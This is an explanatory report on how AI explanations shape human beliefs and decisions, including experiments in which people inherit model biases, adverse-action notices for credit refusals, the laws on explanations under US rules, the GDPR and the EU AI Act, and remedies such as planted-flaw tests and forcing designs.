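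Bauer and colleagues call the pattern a confirmation bias because an ideal reasoner would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it was welcome. That holds if the reader knows how reliable the source is. These experts got no feedback on the model's accuracy, so a strange explanation was also a reason to doubt the model. Someone with good grounds for thinking that balconies raise prices could sensibly give less weight to an explanation that shows the opposite. The study can't distinguish this kind of caution from stubbornness, but with either one, an explanation is least likely to correct the mistakes people are surest about.

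According to the paper, colleagues with different starting beliefs could also disagree more after seeing the same explanations. For instance, recruiters who already think women are less productive might accept any chart that supports this belief, while their colleagues ignore it. The property study only partly supports this prediction, because even confident experts shifted their views slightly towards explanations that contradicted them.

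### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

Beliefs can also carry over to decisions the model was never built for. At the end of the second study, each expert priced one flat in Chemnitz without help. Chemnitz is a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and the model's training data had not included it. These are the average estimates in euros per square metre.

| Help the experts had received earlier | District with few Green voters | District with many Green voters | Difference |
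|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,752 | 5,231 | +479 |
| Predictions | 5,141 | 4,600 | −541 |
| Predictions and explanations | 3,140 | 6,092 | +2,952 |

The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne put the difference between such districts at about €1,265. Experts who had seen those values applied more than twice that difference to a cheaper city. The effect came mainly from the experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters, as one would expect if they were carrying over a new belief.

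The exact amounts are uncertain. Only 59 experts had seen explanations, and each priced a single Chemnitz flat, so each average for that group probably rests on about twenty people. The effect in districts with many Green voters was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The explanations changed what the experts thought a flat in Chemnitz was worth, but their estimates did not become significantly less accurate, so the study doesn't establish that the new prices were worse.

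### Wrong reasons for right answers

The explanations in these studies came from standard methods applied to real models. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn when correct advice comes with false reasons. Their 160 American participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six photographs alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, then six new ones alone.

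OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers made sure every style label was correct. The wrong explanations pointed to things visible in the photograph but gave reasons that belonged to another style. Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy.

| Help with the twelve photographs | Correct in the final test | Change from the first test | Score for written descriptions |
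|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Label only | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The paper's results are much weaker than its abstract's claim that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. People who had seen wrong explanations scored about two points, or roughly an eighth of a photograph, below those who had seen only labels. They scored nine points below those who had seen correct explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and the paper concludes that the data do not support its hypothesis. An earlier version, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), described the same p-value as significant and the hypothesis as supported.

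Most of the nine-point gap was there from the start. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score shows that the group with correct explanations began at about 59% and the group with wrong ones at about 52%. The groups then improved by similar amounts.

Spitzer and colleagues also point out that when the help ended, accuracy fell most among people who had received wrong explanations, but it fell almost as much among people who had received only labels. Compared with people who never had help, the additional fall was 13.1 points after wrong explanations and 12.9 after labels alone. Both groups lost labels that were always correct, which would lower their accuracy whatever they had learned.

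The written descriptions give better evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only labels (p = 0.046), though not significantly less accurately than the other two groups. Some of them may have learned to recognise a style while misremembering what defines it. Six typical photographs would not reveal this, but it could matter if, for example, they later had to teach someone else or judge an unusual building.

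### Picking up a bias without an explanation

People can also absorb a model's errors from its answers alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed participants images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, samples with more dark cells than light were positive for a made-up disease, and for the rest, samples with more light cells were. A simulated AI labelled each sample without giving reasons. It was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

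In two of the three experiments, participants then classified samples without the AI. The table shows how often they got the 40/60 samples wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was gone | People who had not yet used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (199 people) | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Third (197 people) | 37% | 33% | 7% |

The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled and for which the rule gave no answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not used it.

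In the investment game, by contrast, predictions alone had no significant lasting effect, perhaps because it was harder to work out what the AI was doing. A tissue sample has one relevant feature, the balance of colours, and the AI made the same mistake about it ten times, so participants could pick up the pattern without help. A borrower had ten traits that varied together, and twenty predictions are far too few for a person to work out which traits mattered. The explanation gave participants that information. On this account, people can learn a simple bias from answers alone but need an explanation to learn a complicated one. An experiment that varied the number of features could test this.

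Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned the AI's criterion, or may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. People can do worse after losing access to an AI even if they learned nothing false from it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who had solved twelve fraction problems with an AI's help then solved fewer problems alone, and skipped more, than participants who had never had help. The AI group may have included weaker participants, because the study excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems and the AI could solve those problems for its users. Still, reduced effort is a plausible reason for a drop in performance.

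Carelessness explains the results with tissue samples less convincingly. Careless people should make errors in both directions on an evenly balanced sample, but these participants tended to make the same mistake as the AI. This suggests they had learned something from it, though some may also have been careless.

A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), confirmed that the bias carries over and tested whether a simple warning protects against it. Some participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second of three experiments, with 198 people, those who had read the warning later misclassified 13% to 14% of the critical samples when working without the AI, while those who had not read it misclassified 24% to 31%. The warning made no significant difference to how people classified the evenly balanced samples. It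 may have worked mainly by making people less willing to copy the AI in the first place.

People can notice that an AI makes mistakes and still be misled by its advice. In the third experiment of 2023, about 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. In the first experiment of the follow-up, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but its advice still misled them.

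### When the lesson is sound

Explanations can pass on a model's correct findings as well as its mistakes. A model trained on thousands of sales may have found a pattern that an experienced estate agent has missed. Bauer and colleagues see explanations as a way to transfer such knowledge, because neither laypeople nor experts learned it from predictions alone.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* that what people still believe after an explanation is gone depends on how they received it. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. A simulated AI, which was always right, helped with some questions, and later questions tested whether people had learned the relevant fact. The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved.

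| What the AI showed | Learning with the AI | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after people had made a first choice | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and it appeared again in a repeat of the experiment with new participants. Someone who reads "Avocados are a significant source of fat" beside a recommended answer can take the answer and forget the fact. Without the recommendation, they have to use the fact to choose a meal. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations without recommendations than others did.

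The results for buildings fit this account. People who saw correct explanations beside the labels improved by 13.7 points, and people who saw only the labels improved by 13.8, so the explanations did not measurably improve their skill.

Participants in the investment game did learn from explanations that came with predictions, which seems not to fit, but they had much more practice. They saw bars for the same ten traits twenty times, whereas the AI explained each fact about food only once. They also knew that the prediction might be wrong and had their own money at stake, so they had a reason to look at the bars. Bauer and colleagues also measured whether people had changed how much weight they gave the traits, which is a less demanding test than whether they had learned something true.

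People also learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Anyone who remembers a statement about avocados knows more about nutrition, whereas a SHAP value describes a model. Even an accurate SHAP value can leave people with a false belief, as in the earlier example of age and blood pressure. People learn something useful from an attribution only if the model is right and the feature is connected to the outcome in the way they imagine.

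### How long the beliefs last

In these experiments, a "lasting" effect is one that continued after the help ended, usually within the same session. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment took participants about 15 minutes, Vicente and Matute's online follow-up experiments took 13 or 14, and the nutrition test took a median of six. Vicente and Matute's participants went straight from one phase to the next, although they wrote in 2023 that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term". These results don't show what a loan officer would believe months after the software changed.

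In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether claims were true over four weeks, with and without an AI to discuss them with. The AI improved their judgements while they were using it, but their accuracy on new claims without it fell from week to week. The fall was steeper on claims they judged after using the AI than on those they judged at the start of each session, which hints that the AI contributed. But as *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes, the study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims could also have contributed. The study is also only indirectly relevant to explanations, because the AI discussed the claims rather than explaining a model's output.

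*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tested people right after they learned how a robot makes decisions and again after a delay. Participants who saw mistakes or explained the robot's choices to themselves did slightly better on the second test, while the control group did slightly worse. The paper presents this as a sign of better retention, but the groups did not differ significantly, and the study had only about thirty participants.

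Some evidence also comes from a case study by Kwong and colleagues, described by Vicente and Matute, of clinicians whose decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A single case can't rule out other causes, but this one suggests that such learning can happen outside the laboratory without anyone intending it.

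The short experiments could overstate what happens at work, where people forget things and may learn from colleagues or results that they were wrong. They could also understate it, because an analyst who sees the same chart every day gets far more practice than someone who sees twenty cases. A loan officer who trusts patient applicants too much is more likely to discover the mistake from results than one who distrusts competitive applicants, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

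## How does a wrong explanation harm the person a decision is about?

When an organisation turns someone down for a loan, a job or a benefit, that person usually gets at most a short list of reasons, not the model or its attribution chart. They use the reasons to decide whether to correct a mistake in their records, change their circumstances, appeal or give up. A loan officer can compare a misleading chart with later cases, but the applicant has only their own refusal letter.

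The decision and the explanation can each do harm. Suppose a credit file wrongly records a missed payment, and a lender's model rejects the applicant because of it. If the refusal letter gives the missed payment as the reason, the applicant disputes the record and gets the loan two months later. If the letter wrongly gives high debt as the reason, the applicant spends a year paying off debt, applies again and is refused again because the record is still wrong. The bad record causes the first two months of delay, and the wrong explanation causes the rest.

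A wrong explanation can also waste people's time and money when the refusal was correct, because they may work on the wrong problem. An accurate explanation can give the applicant grounds to object to an unfair refusal, though it does not make the refusal fair.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with a group's average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The group can be all applicants, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

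This choice can change the first reason in the letter. In the example below, the applicant needs 60 points to pass and has 35.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 30 | 18 | **20** | 8 |
| Payment record | 20 | 35 | 34 | 15 | **14** |
| Time at address | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

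This person's main problem is income if the comparison is with all applicants, but it is the payment record if the comparison is with those who just passed, who also tend to have low incomes but pay their bills on time. Both answers are correct and the commentary allows both, but an applicant given the first would look for better pay, while one given the second would check the payment record, which may contain an error.

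If a score is a plain sum of points, SHAP gives the same shortfalls with a minus sign, provided it uses the same comparison group and draws missing values independently. A complex model has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method to supply them. The commentary allows lenders to use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But attribution methods often give different results for complex models, and even one method's results can vary between runs. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender estimates SHAP values twice with different random seeds and gets two different sets of important features, so the same applicant could receive either of two letters.

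Lenders also have to turn a model's features into reasons that people can read, usually by grouping them. Suppose income lowers an applicant's score by 12 points, while card balances, a car loan and heavy use of a credit limit lower it by 8, 7 and 6. Income is the top reason if the lender lists each feature separately, but grouping the other three as "debt" puts debt first, at 21 points. Grouping can also hide a problem. If a recent missed payment subtracts 15 points and a long borrowing history adds 12, then "credit history" lowers the score by only 3 and may be left off the list.

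The commentary limits this freedom, since a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. According to the form instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, the lender also can't tick the nearest box on an official sample form if that box doesn't describe the factor it used. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should not give a general reason about credit references.

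Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A short list is easier to read, but it can leave out reasons the applicant needs to know. Suppose an applicant is 50 points below the pass mark and loses 10 points on each of six factors. If the letter lists only four of them, fixing those four would recover 40 points, and the lender would refuse again.

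### Why the top reason can be bad advice

The explanation divides the earlier applicant's risk score of 80 into 50 points for debt and 30 for late payments. The lender refuses anyone who scores 15 or more. The applicant reads that debt was the main reason, uses their savings to clear it and applies again. The late payments alone still give a score of 20, so the lender refuses again.

The attribution was correct, but it divides up the score without using the lender's cutoff, so the attributions would be the same for every lender in this table.

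| Lender refuses at | After clearing the debt (score 20) | After clearing the late payments (score 40) | After clearing both (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| 30 or more | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| 50 or more | Approved | Approved | Approved |

A letter would probably name both problems, but the applicant could not tell from it whether they needed to fix the first problem, either one, or both. If they guess wrong, the savings are gone, and another application may add an enquiry to their credit file. The commentary lists the number of enquiries among the factors that can lower a credit score.

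Lenders get mixed guidance on whether the reasons they give rejected applicants should serve as advice. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*, a training company's blog post, says the reasons should make clear what an applicant would need to fix to qualify in future. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A letter may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. It may also name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

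### Counterfactuals as advice

A counterfactual explanation takes the cutoff into account. From it, the applicant with a score of 80 would learn that the lender would have approved the loan for someone with the same application but neither high debt nor late payments. The lender can check this by running the model on the changed application. Martens and colleagues describe an applicant who receives a list of 100 important features when an income only $200 higher would have been enough. That applicant would be better off with the counterfactual.

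Even an accurate counterfactual may describe something the applicant can't do. For example, someone with a late payment on their record can only wait for it to stop counting. Changing one thing can also change others. If a lender tells someone to earn more and they move to a better-paid job, their time with their current employer falls to zero. The higher income may then not be enough, because the counterfactual was calculated with everything else unchanged. The lender may also have replaced the model or moved the cutoff by the time the applicant returns.

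Most refusals have several counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to show. It can leave out one that would reveal discrimination, as in the earlier example, where the bank would have approved the woman if she had been a man. Even an honest choice can hide a mistake. If the lender would have approved the applicant either with a higher income or without a missed payment that was recorded by mistake, a letter that mentions only income gives the applicant no reason to check the record.

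Counterfactuals can also harm other people's privacy. Some methods use a real past applicant as the example of someone the model would approve. A reader who recognises that person from a few details could learn private facts about them. Martens and colleagues call this an explanation linkage attack.

Counterfactuals are also not enough for someone who suspects an error or discrimination, because that person needs to know what data the lender used and which factors affected the decision.

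### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a forum for bank staff, quotes the regulation's rule that stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

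The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites employment stability when the model does not use it. A letter based on that explanation would break this rule, even if it sounded plausible. If an applicant passes the model's scoring but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so even a perfect attribution of the score would be the wrong explanation.

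In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance on how these duties apply to complex models, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the guidance was that lenders who use complex algorithms, including AI, still have to comply with the notice requirements. The bureau's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows that it withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the proper use of sample forms. According to Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position is that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and brought back only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance.

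The circular's withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statement about complex models, but not the underlying duty. Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons, and the commentary makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that can't work out why its model rejected an applicant therefore has a legal problem.

A more recent change affects what applicants can do with an accurate reason. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that, from 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer contains provisions supporting liability for disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. None of the three main changes concerns the duty to give reasons. But if a model penalises women's colleges and a letter truthfully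 gives the applicant's university as a reason, the applicant has learned about a proxy for gender that may now be harder to challenge under federal lending rules.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when an organisation relies on a credit report. It also covers some decisions about jobs and insurance, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. According to the same publication's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, the notice must tell people that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The notice must also state that the agency that supplied the report did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. A rejected job applicant can therefore look for a mistake in the report without knowing whether it led to the rejection. For loans, listing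 the factors that lowered a credit score does not replace the lender's own reasons.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 the law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct inaccuracies. Someone with a wrongly recorded missed payment could then find the error even if the bank gave high debt as the reason. But a customer whose data are correct would still not know which items affected the decision.

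In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticized AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the guidance ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### A phone contract for €10 a month

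A well-documented European case shows what can happen when a company explains too little. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not providing this information. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, the company had given only limited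 explanations and invoked trade secrets, and Vienna's city council still had to handle enforcement of the court's order.

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it may still have to give the information to a court or authority, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court also indicated that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual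 explanation.

Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Martens and colleagues describe a card company whose detailed fraud warnings help criminals learn to avoid round amounts and spread out their transfers. But under the ruling, a company can't settle the matter just by calling the information secret.

The company's explanation harmed CK, but the case doesn't establish that the assessment was wrong. The assessment may have contained an error, or CK may have been a poor risk for reasons that the score did not reflect. Because the company explained so little, CK had to go to court to find out which. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* states that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

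CK knew that the explanation was inadequate. But someone who receives a plausible but false reason sees no cause to complain, and would usually need access to the model to discover that the reason is false. Court cases are therefore more likely to reveal empty explanations than false ones.

### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements (RGPD, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR right in CK's case concerns automated decisions, whereas the wording of Article 86 clearly also fits a loan officer's decision based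 on a model's output.

The right covers most of the systems in Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Leaseurope, the leasing industry association, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right. The act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, so its start date remains 2 August 2026.

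Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that the Article 86 right has no practical effect until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list is already in the act. The applicant's reading fits the wording of the dates better, but a court might not accept it. The GDPR right does not depend on which reading is correct.

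According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, Article 86 may make only a limited difference because it overlaps with the GDPR right and applies only to high-risk systems.

### How much harm is documented

A single case can't show how often bad explanations delay corrections or block appeals. The examples from Martens and colleagues illustrate what could go wrong and are not reports of real refusals. Balagopalan and colleagues used a simulation to estimate wrong law school decisions. Neither work documents an organisation changing its policy because of a misleading explanation.

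The harm may also fall unevenly. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed another hypothetical case, a tool that tells people why their application to rent a flat failed. The participants thought that brokers and well-informed applicants would use the reasons to improve their next application, while people who were already disadvantaged would keep getting rejected. Even an accurate explanation could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. The report concludes that finding out how real applicants respond will probably require designing and testing such systems with the communities they affect.

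## What makes explanations safer to rely on?

A remedy helps only with the fault it targets. Teaching loan officers to read charts won't fix a model that penalises women, and a fairer model won't fix an attribution method that gives skewed results.

| Remedy | Main fault it addresses | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Test the method on a model with a planted flaw | Method bias | Engineers train extra models before launch |
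| Measure what the explanation adds to the decision | Selective explanation | Staff decide past cases as a trial |
| Have people decide before they see the advice | Reader bias | Staff spend longer on each case |
| Contrast the model's choice with a likely human one | Reader bias | Engineers first study how people decide |
| Describe where the model fails | Selective explanation | Engineers find the failures, and staff read a sentence |
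| Pay people for independent judgement | Reader bias | Staff finish fewer cases |
| Use a model people can read | Method bias | Developers build and test a simpler model |

### Testing a method on a planted flaw

Engineers can give a model a flaw on purpose and check whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One model estimated a patient's age group from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

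A planted flaw is a useful test only if the model has learned it. To check this, the researchers added the tag to images that the model had placed in other age groups. They counted a model as flawed if the tag changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every planted signal did so less than 10% of the time.

They then measured how similar the saliency maps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0. The table shows the range of scores for four gradient-based methods on the hand X-rays.

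| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Flawed model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 |
| Flawed and sound models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35–0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also did so, somewhat less, when the model did not, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a flaw. The method best at finding the tag also gave the most false alarms. On untagged images, most methods produced different maps for the two models, but an engineer normally has no second model to compare. All four methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

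The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model themselves. Without explanations, the median rating for a flawed model was 4. Among people who did not know what flaws to look for, it was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among those who did know, it fell to 2 only with a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as a tag.

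Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the flaw is unknown. Lowering a flawed model's rating from 4 to 3 is some improvement, but one of the methods also lowered a sound model's rating by the same amount, so it may just have made people more cautious. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

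Newer tests cover more kinds of data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti tested nine widely used explanation methods on artificial images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations (*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, September 2026). They determined the correct attribution for part of an input by removing that part and recording how much the model's output changed.

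Even an exact Shapley value would fail this test in the earlier risk-score example, because removing the debt lowers the score by 60 but the debt's Shapley value is 50. A team should therefore choose a test whose correct answer matches the question the explanation's readers will ask.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar test for text. Engineers plant a telltale word, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. Adebayo and colleagues report that when researchers tried this, a method's success depended on the task, the flaw and the dataset, so a team needs to run the test on its own kind of data. Katakam recommends that software show users which attribution method it uses and how faithful that method proved in tests.

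An engineer who already suspects a particular flaw can test the model for it without an explanation, which is useful when the explanation method is poor. Suppose the engineer suspects that a model that screens emails treats the word "urgent" as a sign of fraud. Following the procedure in *UNMASK* (2026), the engineer would collect harmless emails that contain the word. If the model flags 30 out of 100 of these, but only 10 out of 100 harmless emails without the word, the model probably relies on the word. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images, a method that exposed shortcuts that conventional attributions missed.

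### Measuring what an explanation adds to a decision

A method can pass these tests and still provide none of the information people need. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, from June 2025, proposes judging an explanation first by how much it could improve a particular decision, and then by how much it actually improves that decision.

The first step is to list the possible choices and give each result a value. In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1 point, a needless biopsy is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth half a point. With these values, a biopsy is worthwhile if the patient is more likely than not to have the disease.

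To see how the calculation works, imagine 100 patients whose records contain two signs, a shadow on the scan and a raised blood marker.

| Signs in the record | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and raised marker | 20 | 18 |
| Raised marker only | 20 | 12 |
| Shadow only | 20 | 8 |
| Neither | 40 | 2 |

Someone who knew only that 40 of the 100 patients were ill would do best to order no biopsies, which scores 50 points. Someone who made perfect use of the records would order a biopsy for everyone with a raised marker. That finds 30 cases, leaves 60 patients without a biopsy, and scores 30 + 30 = 60 points. The records are therefore worth at most 10 points. If this figure were close to zero, no explanation of the model's output could improve the decision much.

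Next, the team finds out how people decide with the model's prediction but no explanation. Suppose the doctors order a biopsy whenever they see a shadow. They find 26 cases and leave 60 patients without a biopsy, for a score of 56. An explanation could therefore add at most 4 points.

The team then asks which explanation could add those points. A heatmap that marks the shadow shows these doctors what they already know, so it adds nothing. A chart that draws attention to the blood marker could add all four. Finally, the team randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the chart. If those with it score 57, they have gained one of the four points, and training might help them gain the rest.

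The paper proves that an ideal reasoner who has the model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because software calculates the explanation from those two things. Explanations can help real people because people overlook things, such as a blood marker that was in the record from the start.

The researchers applied the method to real hospital records and found that the records could improve biopsy decisions by about a quarter over the best choice without them. But LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example-based explanation added little to the information already in the doctors' decisions, which the researchers simulated by applying a rule to written radiology reports.

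The paper's re-analysis of earlier experiments also shows that the method can miss unfaithful explanations. LIME heatmaps raised people's accuracy at detecting deceptive texts by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so most of the gain can't have come from accurate information about the model. Because an explanation can be useful without being faithful, a team still needs to test the explanation method on a planted flaw.

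The calculation also needs past cases with known outcomes, which a bank lacks for the applicants it rejected. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, although the team can repeat the calculation with a range of values for this.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People often accept advice without examining the explanation that comes with it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt this habit. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

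*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines the last three designs.

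| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed, and people who worked without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. A 30-second delay per case would add half an hour to the day of a loan officer who handles 60 cases.

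The paper suggests that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, which was true for the harder task of choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

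### Explaining why one choice is better than another

Most explanations give reasons for the model's choice without addressing what the reader had in mind. A contrastive explanation compares that choice with a plausible alternative. For someone who wants to lose weight, such an explanation might be that running is a better choice than pilates because it is better cardio exercise.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a second model to predict which exercise a layperson would choose, and used its prediction as the alternative. Their 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people, first alone, then with an AI that was right 71% of the time, then alone again.

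| Help | Correct with help | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted choice than from ordinary explanations. They scored eight percentage points higher on the final test, a statistically significant difference, but the test had only five questions, so the gain was less than half a question per person. The gain was larger among people who are inclined to consider other points of view. The researchers did not test whether the gain lasted.

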